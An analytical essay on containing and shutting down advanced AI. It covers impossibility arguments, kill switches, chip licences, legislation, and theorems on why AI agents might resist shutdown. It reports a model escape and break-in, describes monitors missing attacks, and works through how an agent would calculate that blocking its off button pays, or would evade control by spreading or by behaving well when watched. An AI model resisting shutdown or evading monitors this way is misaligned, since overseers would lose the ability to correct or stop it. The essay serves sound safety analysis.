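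The theorem also concerns all programs at once, but the makers of an AI system need to know about only one. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which takes the dangers of AI seriously, made this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). The response notes that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have proved that a particular operating system does what its designers specified.

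Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this. They argued that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works only for restricted programs such as those that schedule trains, and that people could not restrict a machine in this way if they wanted its help with epidemics or climate change. CSER replied that a very capable AI need not run arbitrary programs just because it can. A person with paper and pencil could in principle work through any program by hand, but this does not make people unpredictable in principle. I think CSER has the better argument about the theorem, though its reply does not show that a superintelligence would be easy to verify.

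 CSER itself warned that complex programs can have consequences nobody intended.

Strictly speaking, the halting problem does not arise for real computers, because their memory is finite. A program with *m* bits of memory and no new input can be in at most 2^m different states. If it runs for that many steps without doing harm, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever through the same harmless steps. In practice, though, no one could wait that long. With just 300 bits of memory, 2^m is about 2 × 10^90, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

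### Blocking whatever the checker cannot clear

A checker can avoid the theorem by blocking every program it cannot confirm is safe. For example, it could run a sealed copy of each program for up to an hour, on the same input that the real program will get, and allow the program only if the copy finishes within the hour and does nothing harmful. This checker would always block HaltHarm. If T finishes early enough for the copy to do its harm within the hour, the checker detects the harm. Otherwise, the copy fails to finish in time.

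But the checker also blocks useful programs. It would block a weather forecast that takes two hours to run, and any web server or heart monitor, because those are meant to run indefinitely. It could approve an AI system only for one short job at a time, with all the input known in advance.

Less crude checkers study the code as well as running it, and the share of safe programs they reject varies widely. Pérez-Acle tested a simple rule on every possible machine of a very small kind. The rule allowed a machine only if it contained no forbidden action, even in a part it would never reach. No unsafe machine got through, but the share of safe machines that the rule allowed fell from 71.9 per cent for machines with three states to 47.3 per cent for those with five. Better methods cleared 98.2 per cent of 483,641 very short programs without a mistake. Engineers already accept rejecting some safe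 programs to keep out unsafe ones. The eBPF checker, for example, admits extensions to the core of an operating system only if it can prove them safe.

Allowing every program that has done no harm by the time limit is much riskier. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches for an even number above two that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. According to Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, no such number exists. The program passed tests of up to a million steps, but it is safe only if the conjecture is true. Programs like this rarely arise by chance. Among 2.2 million random programs, a 128-step test caught every unsafe one that Pérez-Acle could classify. But a superintelligence trying to get past a checker would not write programs at random. The cautious checker blocks any program whose safety it cannot determine, so a machine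 gains nothing by being obscure.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about what a program will do within a time limit must spend roughly the whole limit on some programs. The proof uses Turing's trick again. A program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any early verdict is wrong. A faster checker must make mistakes or leave some programs undecided.

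Other fail-safes make no predictions. A fuse breaks the circuit when the current gets too high, and a monitor can block a forbidden command when a program issues it, without predicting what the program would do next. But both the monitor and the cautious checker depend on a correct description of what to forbid. "Do not harm people" is much harder to define than "send nothing over the network", and a machine might do harm through many steps that each look innocent. Describing harm is a serious difficulty for anyone guarding a superintelligence, but the halting problem does not address it.

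A system that rewrites its own code raises a further problem, because a proof about one version may not apply to the next. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that people could verify a fixed system at one moment, but proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether a system will remain safe after it next modifies itself. The cautious approach also works here, because the makers can require every change to pass a check before it takes effect and reject any that the checker cannot clear. They would lose some improvements, and Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as sacrifices of generality, speed or exactness.

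### The perpetual safety machine

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has a broader argument that people cannot control superintelligence permanently. He put it most memorably in 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, where he compared the task to building a "perpetual safety machine". Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the interview down into premises, including one that Yampolskiy left unstated. In slightly condensed form, the argument is:

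1. A superintelligence would keep changing. It would learn, modify itself and deal with new situations and malicious people.
2. Permanent control would therefore require the most complex software ever written to have no bugs at the first attempt, and none for a hundred years or more.
3. Nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely. (This is the unstated premise.)
4. Verification can approach certainty but never reach it, especially for a system that modifies itself and could store parts of its code elsewhere.
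5. An existential disaster allows no second chance.

Therefore permanent control is impossible, just as a perpetual motion machine is.

The comparison makes the conclusion sound more secure than it is. Conservation of energy rules out every design for a perpetual motion machine, including designs nobody has thought of. Yampolskiy has no equivalent law for safety. The third premise generalises from past software, and most bugs in that software were not disasters. The fourth concerns how certain people can be that a system is safe, and a system can be safe without anyone having proved it. A perpetual motion machine also has to run without outside energy, whereas people can keep inspecting and repairing a fail-safe. Yampolskiy replies that defenders can keep up for a while, but that the gap in intelligence eventually becomes too large. That may be true, but it is a forecast rather than a mathematical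 result.

*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) also offers something closer to a proof. If an AI is given the order "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and obeys by disobeying, so no machine can follow every possible order. This is correct, but a fail-safe does not need a machine that can follow every order, and the order "Stop" contains no paradox.

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that nobody can *guarantee* control, and people rarely demand guarantees. They board aircraft because the chance of a crash is small. If a fail-safe has the same chance *p* of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in *n* years is

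P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Over a century, P is about 9.5 per cent if p is one in a thousand, and about 0.01 per cent if p is one in a million. Yampolskiy is right that any constant risk eventually leads to failure, but the risk need not stay constant. If it started at one in a thousand and halved every year, the total would stay below 0.2 per cent however long the machine ran. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's view that an impossibility proof would have to exclude a low total chance of failure over many rounds of self-modification, and none of the five premises does so.

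Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century at 99.99 per cent or more. In Digital Disruption's *Roman Yampolskiy*, he conceded that one of his arguments might contain a mistake. But even a flawless argument that safety cannot be guaranteed would not support that number, because without a guarantee the risk could be one in ten thousand or close to certain.

He replies that ordinary standards of risk do not apply to a disaster nobody can undo. He told Fridman that people can get a new credit card after a hack, but they will not get a new humanity. He also argued that a system making a billion decisions a second for a hundred years would eventually run into a problem. That is about three billion billion decisions, so a disaster would be very likely even if each decision had only one chance in a billion billion of causing one.

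The acceptable risk of extinction depends on values as well as odds, but the rejoinder also has a practical side. Aviation became safe partly because investigators learned from crashes. Nobody can learn from a disaster that leaves no survivors, or measure how often it happens, so an estimate such as one in a million would rest on theory and on experience with weaker systems. How useful that experience is depends on whether people can recover from early failures. Koçak and colleagues identify this as one of the points on which Yampolskiy disagrees with the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, who expects gradual development and countermeasures to keep the danger manageable. People recovered from the escape of OpenAI's models in July 2026 and could study what had gone wrong. But they would learn much less from such failures about a machine far more capable than anything before it.

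## How AI systems can be shut down today, and when that fails

People who suggest unplugging a dangerous AI usually mean that AI runs on computers, computers need electricity, and somebody controls the supply. They are not usually claiming a mathematical guarantee, but their point is stronger than its critics often admit, because no program, however intelligent, can run on a chip without power.

Cutting the power is only the last step in shutting down an AI system. Somebody first has to notice that the system is dangerous, find out where it is running, and get access to those machines or to the people who control them. They must also be willing to accept the losses that stopping it would cause. All this has to happen before the system does its damage or spreads somewhere else.

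AI companies have only recently begun to take the first step seriously. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes how OpenAI changed its procedures after its models broke into Hugging Face. A second AI now reads the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes as it works) and alerts staff if an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they pause the agent. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate in hindsight.

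Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. According to Axios, the monitor caught eight of the attacks every time, twelve some of the time, and twenty never. Running it more often would help with the twelve, but not with the twenty. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

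### From one building to the whole internet

The easiest system to stop is a model that runs only on its operator's own servers. *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, as saying that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", since "you literally unplug a cable". Staff could also disconnect the servers from the network, which would leave the model running but unable to affect anything outside.

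Shutting down an AI system can take more than unplugging one cable. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT run in several data centres, and a data centre has backup power in case the main supply fails. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes an emergency shutdown as disconnecting both the main and backup power. Outsiders could verify the shutdown from the site's power use, or perhaps from thermal images. If a site also does ordinary computing, cutting all its power would harm unrelated users, so the operator might unplug only the AI chips.

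An operator can also withdraw a model without cutting the power, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that the US Commerce Department placed export controls on two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards. The controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month and the models returned. A leading company can therefore withdraw its newest models from all its customers, at least when the models do nothing to prevent it.

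Shutting down an AI system is harder when it is an agent (an AI that takes actions such as running software or spending money) with permission to act on other people's systems. Its operator can stop the underlying model, and the agent will then make no new decisions. But a payment it has scheduled will still go out, and a program it has installed on a customer's server will keep running. The customer can delete the program and cancel the agent's passwords but cannot stop the model. Someone whose systems the agent has entered without permission might not know whom to contact.

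Software companies already sell tools for part of this problem. The Agent Kill Switch from MuleSoft, a division of Salesforce, lets an operator halt a single request, one agent or a whole company's account, and block the credentials the agent uses. People will hesitate less to stop one agent than to shut down everything. MuleSoft told Axios that the order holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But a tool like this can block only the credentials it has on record.

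Shutting down an AI system may also require several organisations to act together. A-Team Insight points out that an AI application often depends on separate companies in several countries for its model, data and computing. A government's shutdown order might reach one of these companies but not the backup in another country.

A program that has spread over many machines and organisations is the hardest to shut down. In RTL Today's *Debate over potential dangers* (2026), Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, gave the example of an AI-driven worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He said people would have to stop all the copies at the same time, "device by device".

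A simple calculation shows why this is so difficult. Suppose that responders have a 99 per cent chance of finding and stopping each copy, independently of the others. If there is one copy, they will almost certainly succeed. If there are 1,000, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000, and on average ten copies survive. The survivors can then spread again. If each copy makes *r* new ones a day and responders then remove a fraction *f* of the total, the number of copies changes each day by a factor of

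(1 + r)(1 − f)

The number of copies falls only if *f* is greater than *r*/(1 + *r*). Responders must remove more than half of the copies each day if the number doubles daily, and more than 90 per cent if it grows tenfold daily.

This comparison with a worm is too pessimistic in one respect. An ordinary worm can run on almost any computer, but today's most capable models need groups of specialised chips, so they can run in far fewer places. Most of those chips are in large data centres whose owners are easy to identify. This advantage would shrink if capable models came to need less hardware, or if a system could do much of its work through smaller programs.

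Hall reports that Vermeer considers a worldwide shutdown "an almost impossible thing to do". Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines three extreme ways to fight a rogue AI that has already spread across the world. A government could explode a nuclear weapon high above the Earth, creating an electromagnetic pulse to damage electronics over a wide area. It could also try to shut down the global internet, or release a specialised AI to fight the rogue one.

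According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), Vermeer found that none of the three methods was reliable and that all of them risked catastrophic damage to everyone else. 112.ua's *How to kill a rogue AI* explains that the internet has so many cables and spare routes that disconnecting it may be impossible in practice. The rogue AI might also use the specialised AI to its own advantage.

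Vermeer believes local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. His two judgments are consistent, because a system that has spread everywhere must once have been in one place. A shutdown is easiest at that early stage, but that is also when people have the least evidence that they need one.

### Chips that stop without permission

Some researchers want to make shutdown easier by building it into AI chips. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggested to Hall that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities once a minute and stop if the message did not arrive.

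*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains why requiring a chip to have permission to keep running is more reliable than sending it a stop signal. The chip's owner controls what information reaches it and could block an order to stop, but blocking a permission would only shut the chip down sooner. Trains use the same principle in the dead man's switch, a handle or pedal that the driver must keep holding down, so that the train brakes if the driver collapses.

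The permission would be a digital licence that only someone with a secret key could issue. It might last for a fixed time, or cover a fixed number of calculations, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes, so that nobody could finish a very large training run without fresh approval. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys several designs. In one from RAND, a chip with an expired licence would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance. Another would spread thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic the chip needs to work. A chip could also permanently disable itself by blowing microscopic fuses if it detected physical tampering.

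*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that licences should last long enough, perhaps several days, for people to repair a broken connection before the chips stop. But a chip with a week-long licence could run for up to a week after the authorities decided to stop it. If chips renewed their licences at evenly spread times, the average delay would be three and a half days. Nitzberg's one-minute signal would remove the delay, but a two-minute network fault would stop every chip it cut off from the signal.

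The secret keys would also become a target. A thief could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends keeping backups in different places, requiring several independent parties to approve each use of the keys, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

None of this would help soon. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes enforcement inside the chip as still largely theoretical, and notes that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace the chips already in use. A system with access to older chips could keep running on them. Axios reports that the Center for New American Security, a think tank that proposed such licences in 2024, wanted countries to coordinate so that every cutting-edge AI chip would have the mechanism.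 Many governments would object, since whoever controlled the licences could switch off another country's computers.

### Who would press the switch

Even an operator who could reliably shut down an AI system might not do it. Papernot expects cutting off computing power to become less practical as institutions build AI into more of their work, because doing so would also stop legitimate services. He called the likely costs "enormous". A hospital that relied on an AI system to schedule operations or check prescriptions could not simply wait for a safer model.

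*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that a string of outages in November 2026 disrupted email, air travel and banking. Officials found no cyberattack behind them, and nobody had been trying to stop an AI. Someone ordering the emergency shutdown of a widely used model would have to knowingly accept similar disruption.

Operators can reduce the disruption from a shutdown by keeping a backup, such as an earlier version of the model. But an earlier version could easily share the fault that caused the shutdown. A manual procedure would be less likely to share it, but would work only if the staff still knew how to carry it out.

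Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at the Sorbonne, told RTL Today that dependence on AI is a more concrete risk than AI developing a will of its own, and that talk of kill switches can obscure this. Dependence makes a shutdown disruptive whatever has gone wrong, so dependence matters just as much to people who worry about a machine with its own aims. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that even a limited system can be hard to control if people deploy it widely or connect it to important decisions.

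Competition adds to the cost. A company that stops its model loses revenue and customers while its rivals carry on, and Vermeer told Hall that the incentives "are just not aligned" to use a kill switch, even where building one is trivial. Suppose that *q* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm if nobody acts and *C* is the cost of stopping. Counting only average costs, stopping is worthwhile when

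q > C / H

If a shutdown costs $50 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm, society gains from it when the chance of real danger is above 0.5 per cent. But a company that expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, or $1 billion, will not stop until the chance exceeds 5 per cent, so it might act rationally in its own interest and still wait far too long. A rule that applied to every company would narrow this gap, because each would lose less to its rivals by shutting down. In September 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested that kill switches might need to be mandatory.

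Somebody would also have to choose a value for *q*, probably in a hurry and without all the facts. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US officials after a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for national security before they could recommend a response to the president. Eran Kahana, a legal scholar at Stanford, told Hall that companies without the right policies already in place "have no prayer". OpenAI's 30-minute rule is one such policy, and it sensibly requires staff who remain uncertain to pause the agent. Pausing one agent causes little disruption, but the same rule would be much harder to keep to for a model that millions of people were using.

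### What the law required in December 2026

In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the main American bill on AI shutdown, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). At the time, no US law guaranteed that companies could shut down their most powerful models, according to a supporter of the bill quoted by Roll Call.

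The bill would apply to an AI system if its development used more than $100 million worth of computing at American cloud prices, and if the company running it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would have to be able to stop the model, cut off some or all of its users, and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would review the bill's definitions annually.

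The department could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", once it had consulted the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include interference with a lawful shutdown instruction, and unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. They also include a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended. The last category would let the government act before there were deaths or large losses.

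A company could ask the department to reconsider an order within 48 hours but would have to obey it in the meantime, and it could later appeal to a federal court. It would also have to preserve the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that a shutdown would not destroy the model. The fine would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Even the larger fine might not persuade a big company to comply, because the owner of a system that earns more than $7.3 billion a year would lose more revenue by stopping than it would pay in fines. But the department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

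The bill excludes incidents that happen during "red-teaming or other structured testing", in which developers provoke bad behaviour to learn about it. The exclusion has a good reason, since companies might test less if every alarming result could bring an emergency order. But it might exclude the incident that prompted the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and an agent that has broken out is no longer in one. The bill does not define "other structured testing", though, so it is unclear whether the break-in would be excluded.

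In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats have elected to their fourth-highest post, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January, after which its sponsors would have to introduce it again. President Trump has dismissed existential fears about AI as a hoax, and the bill would also need either his signature or enough votes to override his veto.

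A simpler bill has already stalled in the Senate. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Republican, asked for unanimous consent to advance his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States. Companies, not the government, would have decided when to use it. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that another Republican, Rand Paul, blocked the request by objecting. Paul feared that an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into "drug prescription analysis". He proposed a committee to study superintelligence instead, but Kennedy refused because another study could cause delay. Paul's objection applies less to Lieu's bill, whose thresholds exclude most software.

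Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, doubts that any such law is needed yet. According to Giella, he said that AI systems had not reached the point where they "autonomously grab computers and can't be shut down", and he would prefer compulsory monitoring. But a switch built after that point would come too late. Monitoring also doesn't replace a switch, because people need both to notice the danger and to be able to act on it.

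British ministers have so far declined to seek emergency shutdown powers. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the government turn off data centres or AI systems in an emergency, according to Computer Weekly. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed similar powers in the House of Lords and called them a "vital safety net".

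The government rejected the idea on 11 September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes the Cabinet Office telling the BBC that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking models there would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a fair objection to treating a national switch as complete protection, but a weaker one to Sobel's proposal, which would also cover a dangerous system running in a British data centre, where cutting the power could help a great deal.

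The government has since become more openly worried about AI but has not changed its position on the switch. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that humans "must always retain control over AI systems". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, set out plans for an international agreement under which people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong "and step in". The announcement included no new power to shut a system down.

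### When the system works against the switch

Some of these measures would work much worse against a system that tried to defeat them. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only while the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. A software stop command works only if the system cannot alter the software that carries it out, and cancelling an agent's credentials works only if it has no others. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, if a system sabotaged its own shutdown, the department could order the company to shut it down, but the order would help only if the company had another way to do so.

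Cutting the power does not depend on the system's behaviour in the same way. Without electricity, the chips stop whatever program they are running. A chip without a valid licence would also stop, unless its hardware had a flaw. A system could defeat these measures only beforehand, by spreading to other machines or by giving people no reason to act. Licensed chips make spreading harder, because a copy would need a licence wherever it went. They do much less against a system that behaves well whenever people are watching, because the authorities would keep renewing its licence every minute.

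## Whether a superintelligent machine would resist being switched off

The motive premise is that a superintelligence would have reason to defeat the fail-safes people built. Its defenders start from the fact that a machine cannot finish its work while it is off. They do not assume that the machine would hate people, fear death or feel anything at all.

### Why almost any goal is enough

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument at a conference in Memphis in March 2008. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, said that even a chess robot would resist being turned off unless its makers designed it very carefully. The robot assigns value to games of chess and can't play any once it is off, so it gives a very low rating to any action that leads to being switched off. Omohundro expected the same of any system, however it works, that takes the actions most likely to achieve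 its goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, wrote that his nine-year-old nephew easily followed the logic, though some red-faced adults had stood up at his lectures to dispute it.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) developed the idea into the general thesis of instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Such goals include staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping one's present final goals.

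A small example shows how the reasoning works. Suppose that a machine counts finishing its task as worth 1 and being off before it finishes as worth 0. It expects somebody to press the off button with probability 0.2. It can block the button, which always works but costs it 0.05 in time and effort. Its two options are then worth:

Leaving the button alone: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

Blocking the button: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

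Blocking is better, and the calculation is the same whether the task is curing a disease or making paper clips.

But the machine's choice depends on how likely someone is to press the button. If the chance were only 0.03, leaving the button alone would be worth 0.97, and the machine would not block it. A machine doing a short job that nobody is likely to interrupt therefore has little reason to interfere with the button.

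The machine's chance of success matters too. Suppose that blocking works with probability *s*, and that people switch the machine off after a failed attempt. Blocking is then worth *s* − 0.05, which is more than 0.8 only if *s* is above 0.85. The same reasoning that would lead a strong machine to block the button might lead a weak one to leave it alone, so the weak machine's good behaviour would be poor evidence of how the strong one would behave.

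Bostrom argues, however, that a program that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, as long as another carries on with the same goal. He regards keeping the goal as, in a sense, more fundamental than survival. On this account, a machine might accept a shutdown for maintenance but resist one that would let its makers change its goal.

Russell quotes Yann LeCun as writing that there is "no reason for AIs to have self-preservation instincts", and that they will not have such "emotions" unless people build them in. LeCun may well be right about instincts, and Bostrom agrees that an artificial mind need not value its own survival. But Russell replies that self-preservation would appear anyway, as a subgoal of whatever objective people did build in. The machine in the example has no survival instinct, only a task and the ability to compare 0.95 with 0.8. Bostrom finds Omohundro's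 word "drive" misleading for a similar reason. Few people have a drive to fill in a tax return, but most do it because the trouble caused by not doing it would interfere with their other aims.

The reply to LeCun assumes that the machine has a goal that being off would hinder, and that it knows it could be switched off. Not every AI system meets these conditions. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. MuZero almost certainly doesn't know that people could shut it down and couldn't prevent them if it did, so what it wants, if anything, doesn't affect whether it stops. But AI companies are trying to build agents that understand the wider world and pursue goals in it, because such agents would be more useful. Thornley adds that the argument applies even if a machine doesn't literally know or want anything,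 as long as it acts as though it does, in the way that MuZero acts as though it wants to checkmate its opponent.

### Whether a more intelligent machine would be kinder

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It challenges some people's hope that a machine clever enough to defeat every fail-safe would also be wise enough not to harm anyone. Russell illustrates the thesis with a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because its makers improve its driving.

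The orthogonality thesis has exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very simple system might have no room for complicated goals, and that an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the thesis, that nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment, from a weak version, that each pairing is possible in some environment. Its counterexamples apply only to the strong version. They do little to support the hope that a superintelligent machine would be kind, because that hope requires intelligence to lead to good goals in general.

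Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about whether reason can lead an agent to better goals. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) places Bostrom with David Hume, who held that reasoning about means is compatible with any end. Derek Parfit and Peter Singer, on the other side, hoped that the ability to reason might bring moral insight. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully understands them, a machine might be superb at planning and lack whatever it takes to understand them.

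This defence is in tension with Bostrom's own definition of superintelligence, which covers virtually every field people care about, including ethics. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, points out that a superintelligence must therefore be able to reason about ethics far better than people can, but considers it highly uncertain how far the machine would apply that ability to its own goals in ordinary circumstances. It might understand ethics without adopting ethical goals, as a historian can understand a religion thoroughly without converting to it.

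The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of goals people had set for it would have to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replies that the machine might understand those problems, but they would not count against its plan if its objective left them out.

Better moral reasoning might not give people what they want, either. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that neither philosophers nor the public agree on the best moral code, and that a machine with a duty not to lie or kill might not care whether people flourished. *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (Rudnick, 2019) imagines a superintelligence concluding that the most ethical act is to release a gas that leaves people unable to feel anything but happiness.

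Even a machine whose values everyone admired might resist being switched off. A kind machine working to cure a disease would care more about finishing than an indifferent one would, and it might block the shutdown for the patients' sake if it thought its operators were making a mistake. The machine's kindness is therefore a stronger objection to the harm premise than to the motive premise.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which goals are possible, and Bostrom does not claim that it shows which are likely. It removes one reason to expect machines to be safe, but expecting them to resist being switched off requires a separate argument.

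### Thornley's theorems

Thornley tried to find out exactly what an agent must be like to interfere with its own off button. He considers an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. In the simplest case, its choice affects only the chance of a press. Thornley's First Theorem states that an agent which prefers to stay on will reliably try to prevent a press, and one which prefers to be off will reliably try to cause one, if the agent meets six conditions:

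- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead and takes account of what it would choose then.
- It doesn't mind, in itself, whether it has interfered with the button.
- Moving probability between outcomes that it ranks equally makes no difference to it.
- If it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C.
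- If it prefers A to B, it prefers a better chance of getting A instead of B.

The proof works like the numerical example, but the agent no longer has to assign numbers to outcomes. Interfering changes only the chances of each outcome, and the agent has no objection to interfering, so it picks whichever action makes its preferred outcome most likely.

An agent that did not care whether it was on or off would escape this result. Thornley's Second Theorem suggests that a useful agent would rarely be so indifferent. He imagines an agent that prefers discovering more facts to fewer. It might discover from zero to five facts in either a short life or a long one, which gives 36 ways to pair a short life with a long one. Suppose it is indifferent between three facts in a short life and two in a long one. Since it prefers four facts to three in a short life, it must prefer four in a short life to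 two in a long one. By this reasoning, it can be indifferent about at most six pairs. In the other 30 or more, it has a reason to care whether someone presses the button.

The Third Theorem covers cases where interfering requires a sacrifice, as it usually does. An agent patient enough to prefer 101 facts tomorrow to 50 today would give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would stop it from getting the 101. The more patient the agent, the more it would sacrifice, and people want patient agents because impatient ones are bad at long projects. The Second and Third Theorems apply only to agents that can rank any two prospects or regard them as equal. Thornley has since explored agents that cannot always do this, although this limitation can reduce how much they achieve.

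The third condition on the list looks easiest to break, because developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button. Thornley thinks this could be part of a solution but doubts it would be enough. The agent might learn to avoid only the kinds of interference its trainers had thought of. Its dislike might also be too weak. In the numerical example, if the machine counts interference as a loss of *r*, blocking is worth 0.95 − *r*, so any *r* above 0.15 will stop it. If finishing the task were worth 10 instead of 1, leaving the button alone would be worth 8 and blocking 9.95 − *r*, so *r* would have to exceed 1.95. A dislike that held throughout training could therefore fail the first time the machine saw a chance to achieve something worth much more.

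### What training leaves open

Thornley's theorems apply to an agent that already has certain preferences. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), the DeepMind researchers Krakovna and Kramar asked which preferences training is likely to produce. They considered reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and quite different goals can fit the same rewards. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent was rewarded for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end anyway, because it had learned a goal that fitted its training perfectly but was not the one its trainers intended.

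Krakovna and Kramar then imagine the agent in a situation unlike anything in its training, where only one action shuts it down. They assume it is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. Suppose one such goal gives 5 points for shutting down, which the agent can collect only once, and 1 point for each visit to some other state. If later visits count for less, so that all the visits together are worth 3 points, the agent will shut down. If the two rewards are swapped, the visits are worth 15 points in total and shutting down is worth 1, so the agent stays on. The agent never encountered either state in training, so the swapped goal fits its training just as well as the original.

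If there are *n* states that the agent could keep returning to in this way, every goal that favours shutdown has at least *n* counterparts that favour staying on. The share of goals for which the agent avoids shutdown is then at least

n / (n + 1)

The share is half with one such state, 90 per cent with nine, and 99 per cent with 99. Krakovna and Kramar state their simplifying assumptions: the agent learns a goal, its rewards are never negative, it cares a great deal about the distant future, and nothing it can reach from the new situation is familiar from training.

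The result depends most heavily on the assumption that all the fitting goals are equally likely. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the philosopher David Thorstad calls this assumption implausible. Someone who comes across an unattended pet albino snake will usually not steal it, even if they have never seen an albino snake, because they have learned about theft in general. Thorstad argues that today's AI models also learn general features of situations. A model that has learned to honour requests to stop may well honour them in new situations too. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to the earlier theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, on which Krakovna and Kramar built. It argues that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is a poor guide to what it will do with the values it has.

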